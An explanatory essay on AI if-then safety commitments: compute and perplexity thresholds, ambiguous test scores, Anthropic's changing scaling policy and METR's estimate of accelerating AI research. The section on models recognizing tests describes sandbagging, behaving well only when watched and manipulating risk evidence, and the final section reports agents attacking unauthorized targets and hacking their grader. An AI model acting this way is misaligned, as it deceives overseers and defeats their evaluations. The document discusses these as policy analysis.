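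In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that a developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but loses these powers over every copy of the weights that somebody downloads. If testers discover a dangerous capability after the weights are public, the developer can no longer keep a commitment to withdraw the model. A trigger for an open model therefore has to apply before release and allow for improvements that other people might make afterwards.

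### How 10²⁶ aged

A trigger can also fail because its signpost gradually stops tracking the danger. Governments often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a signpost, because developers can measure it easily and predict it before training starts. In 2023, a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 later used the same figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk.

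Koessler and colleagues considered training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommended it only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Missing a dangerous model at this stage is worse than raising a false alarm, because the closer look will correct false alarms, while a missed model may not be examined again.

By late 2026, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations was missing many models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion where one reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models might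 still have used more.

The threshold became outdated because developers learned to get more from the same amount of computing. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

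凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish calling 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point for regulation and saying the company has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But if efficiency improves threefold each year, a tenfold cut would keep the threshold current for only about two more years. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. These criteria would stay useful for longer but are harder to measure.

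### A limit based on prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, because AI's general abilities come largely from learning to predict text. Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He suggests that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and pass each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

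A limit on log-perplexity is an if-then commitment for people who can't name the capability they fear. It doesn't require a test for bioweapons or self-replication, so it might catch a danger that nobody has thought of. But it is harder to tell whether the limit is in the right place, because nobody can connect a log-perplexity of 0.69 with a particular harm.

The measurement must also be comparable across companies. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and companies usually average the prediction error over these. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100 units, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 160. Their averages are 0.77 and 0.63, so a rule that stops training when the average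 falls below 0.70 would stop only the second. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

Another problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that today's models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher by improving the later stage alone. If so, a company could stay within the limit and still build the system it was meant to delay.

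Companies could cheat as well. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle to tell a subtler one from an ordinary change in training methods. A limit would also encourage companies to stockpile better algorithms, so progress could be very fast if somebody lifted or broke the limit.

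Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would give people time to prepare, and companies could amend the standard as they found its weaknesses. To amend it, companies would have to share information they usually keep secret. For example, legislators who chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations couldn't easily tell how outdated it had become until Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 how little computing its models had needed.

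## When it is unclear whether a threshold has been crossed

The regulator's test either flagged a danger or gave a clear result. Most real tests produce a score instead, and somebody has to decide which scores count as a flag. Any cut-off risks two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag when no accident is coming, and a missed alarm is a clear result when one is. As before, the regulator loses 10 units by buying needlessly and a net 490 by failing to buy before an accident.

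Suppose safe AI models score 50 on average, and dangerous models, which would cause the accident unless someone intervened, score 70. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of models are within 10 points of their group's average. A score of 40 is reassuring and 80 is alarming. A score of 60 is equally common among safe and dangerous models, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether a model is dangerous. It lies in the middle of a grey zone, where the evidence no longer shows that the risk is low but doesn't yet show that it is high.

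### Where to put the cut-off

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among dangerous models than among safe ones. Here it is 1 at a score of 60, about 7 at 70 and about 55 at 80. By Bayes' rule, people should multiply their odds of an accident by this ratio, then act if the result is above the break-even odds. For someone whose credence before the test was p, that means acting when

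likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [p*/(1 − p*)].

The last factor is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed one, which is 10/490, or 1/49. The other factor depends only on the person's credence before the test. For Ann, at 0.5%, it is 199, so she should buy the safeguard only if the likelihood ratio is at least about 4. Someone at 0.1% needs a ratio of about 20. Ben, at 5%, needs only 0.39, so he should buy it even if the score is slight evidence of safety.

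| Credence before the test | Likelihood ratio needed | Cut-off score | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 75 | 0.6% | 69% |
| 0.5% (Ann) | 4.1 | 67 | 4.5% | 38% |
| 5% (Ben) | 0.39 | 55 | 30% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.08 | 47 | 60% | 1% |

To choose the cut-off, the advisers have to estimate how likely an accident is, which the trigger was supposed to spare them from arguing about. Anyone who knows the stakes can also infer that estimate from the cut-off. A cut-off of 60 suits a person who put the danger at 2% before the test, and a cut-off of 75 suits a person who put it at 0.1%. A company that announces a cut-off is therefore acting as if it held a particular credence, whether or not anybody there has thought about it. This credence is easier to defend than a p(doom) because it concerns one model and one kind of accident.

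Ann and Ben can still compromise on a cut-off of 60. Compared with their own preferred cut-offs, this would raise the loss each expects from errors by less than 1 unit per model. Ben would expect a loss of 5.4 units instead of 4.6, whereas Ann's cut-off would raise it to 9.8. Ann would expect a loss of 2.0 units instead of 1.4. With a more precise test, whose standard deviation was 5 instead of 10, their preferred cut-offs would be 3 points apart instead of 12.

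### Two burdens of proof

Few regulators or companies calculate a likelihood ratio. They are more likely to choose a burden of proof, such as "act unless danger is ruled out" or "act once danger is shown". The choice matters only when the evidence neither rules danger out nor shows it. Suppose a score below 50 rules danger out, because only 2% of dangerous models score that low, and a score above 70 shows danger, because only 2% of safe models score that high. For a score from 50 to 70, the first rule requires action and the second does not.

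| Rule | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Cost of errors Ann expects | Cost of errors Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless danger is ruled out | 50% | 2% | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Act once danger is shown | 2% | 50% | 1.5 | 12.5 |

Ann should want proof of danger and Ben should want proof of safety. Someone whose credence is exactly 2%, the safeguard's break-even probability, should be indifferent between the two rules. People who argue about who should bear the burden of proof may therefore still be arguing about probability.

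Ruling out danger also takes evidence that a developer may not have. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticized the survey's small sample and its framing. Other evidence reassured METR, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

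A regulator that had only Anthropic's report and followed the rule "act unless danger is ruled out" would have acted against a risk that METR considered very low. Some of the reassuring evidence also appeared only after Anthropic had released the model, too late to help anyone decide whether to release it.

### The biological threshold

Anthropic chose the cautious burden of proof for biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 safeguards mainly address people with modest resources and expertise who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had the dangerous capability, but it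 activated these safeguards for the model because it could not rule that out.

In one of the tests behind that decision, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, according to the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests. This is a large improvement on a written exercise, but someone with a much better plan might still fail in the laboratory. The result therefore doesn't show how much the model would increase an attack's chance of success.

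OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a computer to carry out tasks. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Further testing did not settle the question. When it revised its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests, it said, wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. A pass is weak evidence of danger if most safe models pass too. For example, if 98% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio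 of only 1.09 and should raise Ann's credence from 0.5% to 0.54%.

Laboratory trials test the danger more directly. Anthropic supported an extensive one and called the results ambiguous, partly because developers have more powerful models by the time such long studies finish. The research organization Active Site ran a trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted harmless versions of tasks involved in making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. However, the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

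So the models might have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances of success, and the trial proves neither danger nor safety. Even a clear result would have applied only to models from mid-2025. If a trial takes a year and new models arrive every few months, developers will have replaced the models it tested by the time it ends.

Anthropic could be cautious about ASL-3 because a false alarm would not have been a disaster. It described the costs to the company as reasonable. The same burden of proof would be much harder to accept if the required safeguards were more than any single company could implement. Anthropic gives the example of protecting model weights against the most capable states, which RAND has described as "currently not possible". A developer that had to do this whenever it couldn't rule out a danger might have to stop work because of an ambiguous test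 result.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but it found that its own doubts about whether a model had crossed one made its case weak. A company that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can still decide to take precautions itself, but it will find it harder to convince a competitor who thought danger less likely to begin with and would reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

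Deciding to act also did not guarantee that the safeguards were working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, which it had not noticed earlier, and revised its past assessment of that risk. A regulator therefore has to check whether the safeguards promised in an if-then commitment are working, as well as whether the threshold has been crossed.

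### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic has a different kind of threshold for AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The company can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

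- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without them.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

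Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one year. That is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it hadn't reached this threshold but said "we are less confident in this assessment", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. Its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research but was not slowing development broadly.

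The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The measurements are so rough that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing, but it would determine whether the threshold had been crossed if people applied it literally.

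METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because a warning should come before the danger. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

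METR published a broader study on the same day, November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, considered the findings significant because most public information about AI and its risks had come from the companies themselves. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

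| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 | – |

Treating the index's range of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, so a doubling has been neither shown nor ruled out. The baseline is also open to dispute. If the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much was 20% faster than METR's comparison period, using it as the baseline would lower the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.6.

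METR's evidence was clearer on the other conditions. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would easily count as a substantial part. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

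Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing the details of a dangerous speed-up could spread it. But the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and little of the evidence for it, so how far someone should revise their credence depends largely on how much they trust METR.

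Even people with similar information read the threshold differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, based on the report and the company's policy. Cotra was writing in November, so this doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July.

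### Crossing a threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during this dispute. US companies must first file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, that describes their business and its risks. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's statement. In the original, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, the company acknowledged that this had already happened.

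In a second amendment, on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

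Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. A company that waited for the benchmarks would act late. Planners on the Thames also start work before the rising water reaches its limit, but they start at a water level that anyone can measure. Anthropic's trigger now depends partly on a forecast. The policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be before it "expects" a doubling, so one executive might say it does at 51% confidence and another only at 90%.

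Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from describing forecasts, among other material. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The threshold has therefore been met on the basis of a private probability that the company hasn't published, although people introduced the threshold to avoid relying on such probabilities.

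A low standard of evidence makes sense here if responding unnecessarily would do little harm. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, do ambitious security research, test its models for dangerous behaviour and have outsiders review its risk reports. If the expected doubling never happened, it would have spent money on useful precautions without stopping its research. A pause would need stronger evidence, because each false alarm would do much more harm. Anthropic's policy allows for this by suggesting earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. However, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify or ignore thresholds they cross in ways that seem harmless.

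### When a model recognizes the test

Better measurements would leave fewer unclear cases, but the most capable models are becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on additional information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

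METR can write harder tasks, given enough time and money, but harder tasks won't help if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently. It might pass an alignment test by behaving well only while it suspects someone is watching, or appear harmless on a capability test by underperforming on purpose.

If half of the dangerous models that the regulator's original test would have caught hid their abilities in this way, the test would flag only 40% of dangerous cases, and its result shouldn't change either adviser's decision about the safeguard. Ben, as before, should want the safeguard whatever the result. A flag would raise Ann's credence only to just under 2%, so she should narrowly refuse the safeguard even then.

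A model may suspect that it is being tested without hiding anything. If it were equally suspicious during ordinary work, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. The danger is greatest when a model can tell tests from ordinary work, because then its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave outside one.

Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't guarantee it will always be able to make a strong case against sabotage by its models, partly because they may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that once AI systems automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, so reviewers would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated key evidence. A developer that has to rule out danger would then need evidence that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour in tests. Anthropic's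 planned logs could provide some, but it intends to use AI to analyse those too.

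## Whether a stated threshold binds those who state it

Even a clear test result leads to action only if the people who promised to act still want to, or have to. People usually set a threshold when action is far off and they give up little by promising it. When the time comes, acting may mean delaying a product that is ready to sell. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a similar problem in government, where the best policy to announce may no longer be the best to carry out once people have relied on the announcement.

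Suppose a company with Ann's credence of 0.5% promises to buy the safeguard if the regulator's original test flags a danger. That test flags 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, so the company expects a flag about one time in ten, and the promise costs it about 1 unit on average. The goodwill it gains might easily be worth more than that. Once a flag appears, the safeguard costs 10 units. The company's credence rises to 3.9%, and the safeguard now saves society an expected 19 units. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the loss from an accident, the safeguard saves it an expected 1.9 units. The company therefore gains about 8 units by breaking its promise, unless it would lose at least that much in fines, staff or reputation.

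A company can avoid acting on its stated threshold without openly refusing to. It can dismiss a warning that the threshold has been crossed as a false alarm, or publish a new policy with a different threshold before anyone asks about the old one.

### The Bank of England's 7%

On August 7, 2013, the Bank of England said that it intended to keep its interest rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. Its governor, Mark Carney, wanted households and companies to spend without fearing an early rise. The Bank thought unemployment would probably stay above 7% until at least mid-2016. It also listed three conditions that would cancel the promise, including a forecast of inflation at 2.5% or more 18 to 24 months ahead.

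Unemployment fell much faster than the Bank expected, to 7.1% in figures published in January 2014. On February 12, the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader assessment of spare capacity in the economy and said rates would rise only gradually. Unemployment was 6.9% in the figures published in April. The Bank kept its rate at 0.5% until August 2016, when it cut the rate to 0.25%, and didn't raise it above 0.5% until August 2018.

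The Bank hadn't broken its word. It had promised only that it wouldn't raise rates before unemployment fell to 7%, and Carney had said from the start that 7% was not a trigger. It also had a good reason to change the rule. Companies were hiring while productivity stagnated, so unemployment was a worse guide to inflation than the Bank had expected, and by the end of 2014 inflation was only 0.5%. But the new rule also suited the Bank because it didn't want to raise rates during a weak recovery, and the Bank lost credibility by making the change. In June 2014, the MP Pat McFadden compared it to an "unreliable boyfriend" because of its changing signals.

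The Office for National Statistics measured unemployment, so the Bank of England couldn't avoid its 7% threshold by misreporting the figure. It had to change the rule in public. AI companies mostly don't face this constraint, because they usually write the rule, design the test and interpret the result themselves.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest-running example among AI companies. The first version, from September 2023, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures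 to keep the risk acceptable.

The policy had an escape clause, a footnote that let Anthropic drop a commitment under stated conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how this clause widened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

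Anthropic has published a history of the policy, which includes these changes:

| Version | Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; regular testing every six months instead of three; the threshold for autonomous replication becomes a prompt for more testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for automating AI research |
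| 2.2 | May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied promise to pause alone; new risk reports and safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request outside review of risk reports |
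| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 followed later in the year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the research and novel-weapons thresholds since the previous report.

Some of these changes added scrutiny, while others relaxed a requirement around the time it became inconvenient. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval after completing one round of tests three days late, explaining that rushing tests made them worse. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the earlier version had already excluded some insiders working for states, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

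The research threshold moved further. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold and the next one up with a single threshold at roughly the higher level. Anthropic had by then voluntarily published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so it had done some of the work, but it no longer had to reach a favourable conclusion to proceed.

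### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and it no longer specified detailed safeguards for future levels.

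Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison when deciding to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The accompanying roadmap sets public safety goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments".

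The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. The policy requires no delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. Anthropic wrote that such a race had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

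OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Neither company had promised a pause as prominently as Anthropic, so their provisions attracted less attention.

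### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to create urgency. If a company says publicly that training a certain model is unsafe without a certain safeguard, its staff will try hard to have the safeguard ready. That works even if the commitment isn't "ironclad", because falling short would be embarrassing. Another goal was to try out practices that governments could later require.

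Anthropic says the policy did create this urgency. The company developed better classifiers for dangerous biological requests to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. A promise can therefore change behaviour before anyone knows whether the company that made it would keep it.

But the pressure to prepare also gives a company a reason not to find that it has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its justifications for version 3.0, since declaring a higher capability level could have required very costly safeguards or a pause. This can matter even if the company doesn't lie. On the regulator's graded test, where safe models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, Ben's cut-off of 55 misses 7% of dangerous models. A company with Ben's credence that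 bears only a tenth of the loss would do best with a cut-off of about 68, which misses 41%. If the required response lost the company 40 units instead of 10, its best cut-off would be about 82, which misses 88%.

So a more demanding promised response can make the test less useful if the company that has to respond also interprets the results. Outsiders would struggle to detect the problem from the cut-off alone. A cut-off of 68 is almost the same as the 67 Ann would choose if she counted the whole loss, so a company that expects to escape most of the harm looks like one that doubts the danger.

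Some of the old targets were also more than any one company could meet, such as security against the most capable states. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it dropped the promise before reaching those levels. This is more honest than waiting for the threshold and then reinterpreting it, but it means nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have paused.

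Its main reason was competition. If one company paused while less careful ones continued, those companies would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the risk of an accident, and a company that pauses alone loses 90 units of business, mostly to the other four. Its pause removes 90% of its own share, or 18% of the total risk. Even if it counts the accident's full loss of 1,000 units as its own, it should pause alone only when the chance of an accident is above 50%. If all five paused together, customers would have nowhere else to go. If the five then lost only 90 units between them, the joint pause would be worthwhile when the chance of an accident is above 10%.

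A company that puts the risk at 20% can therefore refuse to pause alone and sincerely ask for a law that would make everyone pause. To outsiders, it looks much like a company that wants credit for caution without giving anything up. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation, and in March 2026 they thought its efforts were lagging.

### Broken trust and weaker signals

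The case against version 3.0 starts with people's belief that the promise to pause in earlier versions was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave this impression despite the escape clause and failed to correct people who held it. They note that Karnofsky called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the biggest change in version 3.0, while others argue that the commitment had been stronger than "implied" suggests. People who supported Anthropic because of that promise have reason to trust its next promise less.

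In a strict sense, the policy never bound Anthropic. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but needn't give advance notice. A rule delaying any change by a year would have made the promise to pause binding for at least that long, enough to cover several models. It would also have slowed honest corrections, which is a real drawback when developers are still learning what to test for.

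A pause may matter more as a signal than for the risk it removes directly. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had stopped, people would have believed that it considered the risks serious, and governments might have acted. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the decision to continue won't have the same effect. In the five-company example, a lone pause removes at most 18% of the risk, but that assumes the other four companies ignore it. If the pause had a one-in-four chance of prompting the other four to join, the expected reduction would double to 36%.

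Other companies might also follow Anthropic's retreat without adopting its reports. Eleven had published similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the change to weaken commitments in practice. He also objected that version 3.0 sets no condition a model must meet before release, and worried that without a promise to pause, Anthropic would stop maintaining the ability to pause. To keep that ability, a company has to plan its contracts and computing around the possibility of stopping.

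Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's dropping of its promise to pause rather negatively, but ended with a more positive view. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they considered the loss of the promise smaller than it looked. They also thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would either have obeyed it and fallen behind, or used the escape clause and had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred an open change with added transparency to either of these, and thought that the reports and roadmap partly made up for the lost promise. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so they wanted more commitments that didn't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work.

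### Goals without penalties

The roadmap offers some evidence about how a company treats goals it is free to change. By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had finished one of these goals more than two months early. It had built an automated system that searches for ways around its biological weapons classifiers, and had compared the system with the people who compete for its bug bounties. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

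Other goals slipped or changed. Anthropic moved the first deadline for its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It later said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the necessary physical security. It retired a goal of checking that its models follow their published principles, partly because one of the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic explained each change publicly, but none of the changes had any consequences for its products.

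Similarly, a company that can continue regardless of what it writes in a risk report has less reason to understate the danger, but readers also have less reason to expect the report to change anything. The company still has some incentive to understate the danger, because customers, regulators and investors read the reports. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that research had accelerated by less than a factor of two when its central estimate was barely below two, even though crossing that threshold would not have required a pause.

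In November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, as Karnofsky's argument would predict, since a company should find it easier to admit crossing a line when the consequences are manageable. But Anthropic was also selling shares, and US law punishes companies that mislead investors about their risks. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged its candour as much as the milder policy did.

### Triggers from 2020

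People also get used to each advance, so a threshold that once seemed obviously alarming can seem routine by the time a model crosses it. To counter this, advocates of "retroactive" if-then commitments propose asking what triggers careful people would have written in 2020, before AI companies had so much revenue to protect, and then doing whatever those triggers would now require.

Someone in 2020 might well have written, "Stop and investigate if AI agents attack computers that nobody told them to attack." This has since happened. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Another plausible trigger is AI that doubles the pace of its own development, which Anthropic now expects to see. Anyone who had committed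 to pause at either threshold would have to pause today.

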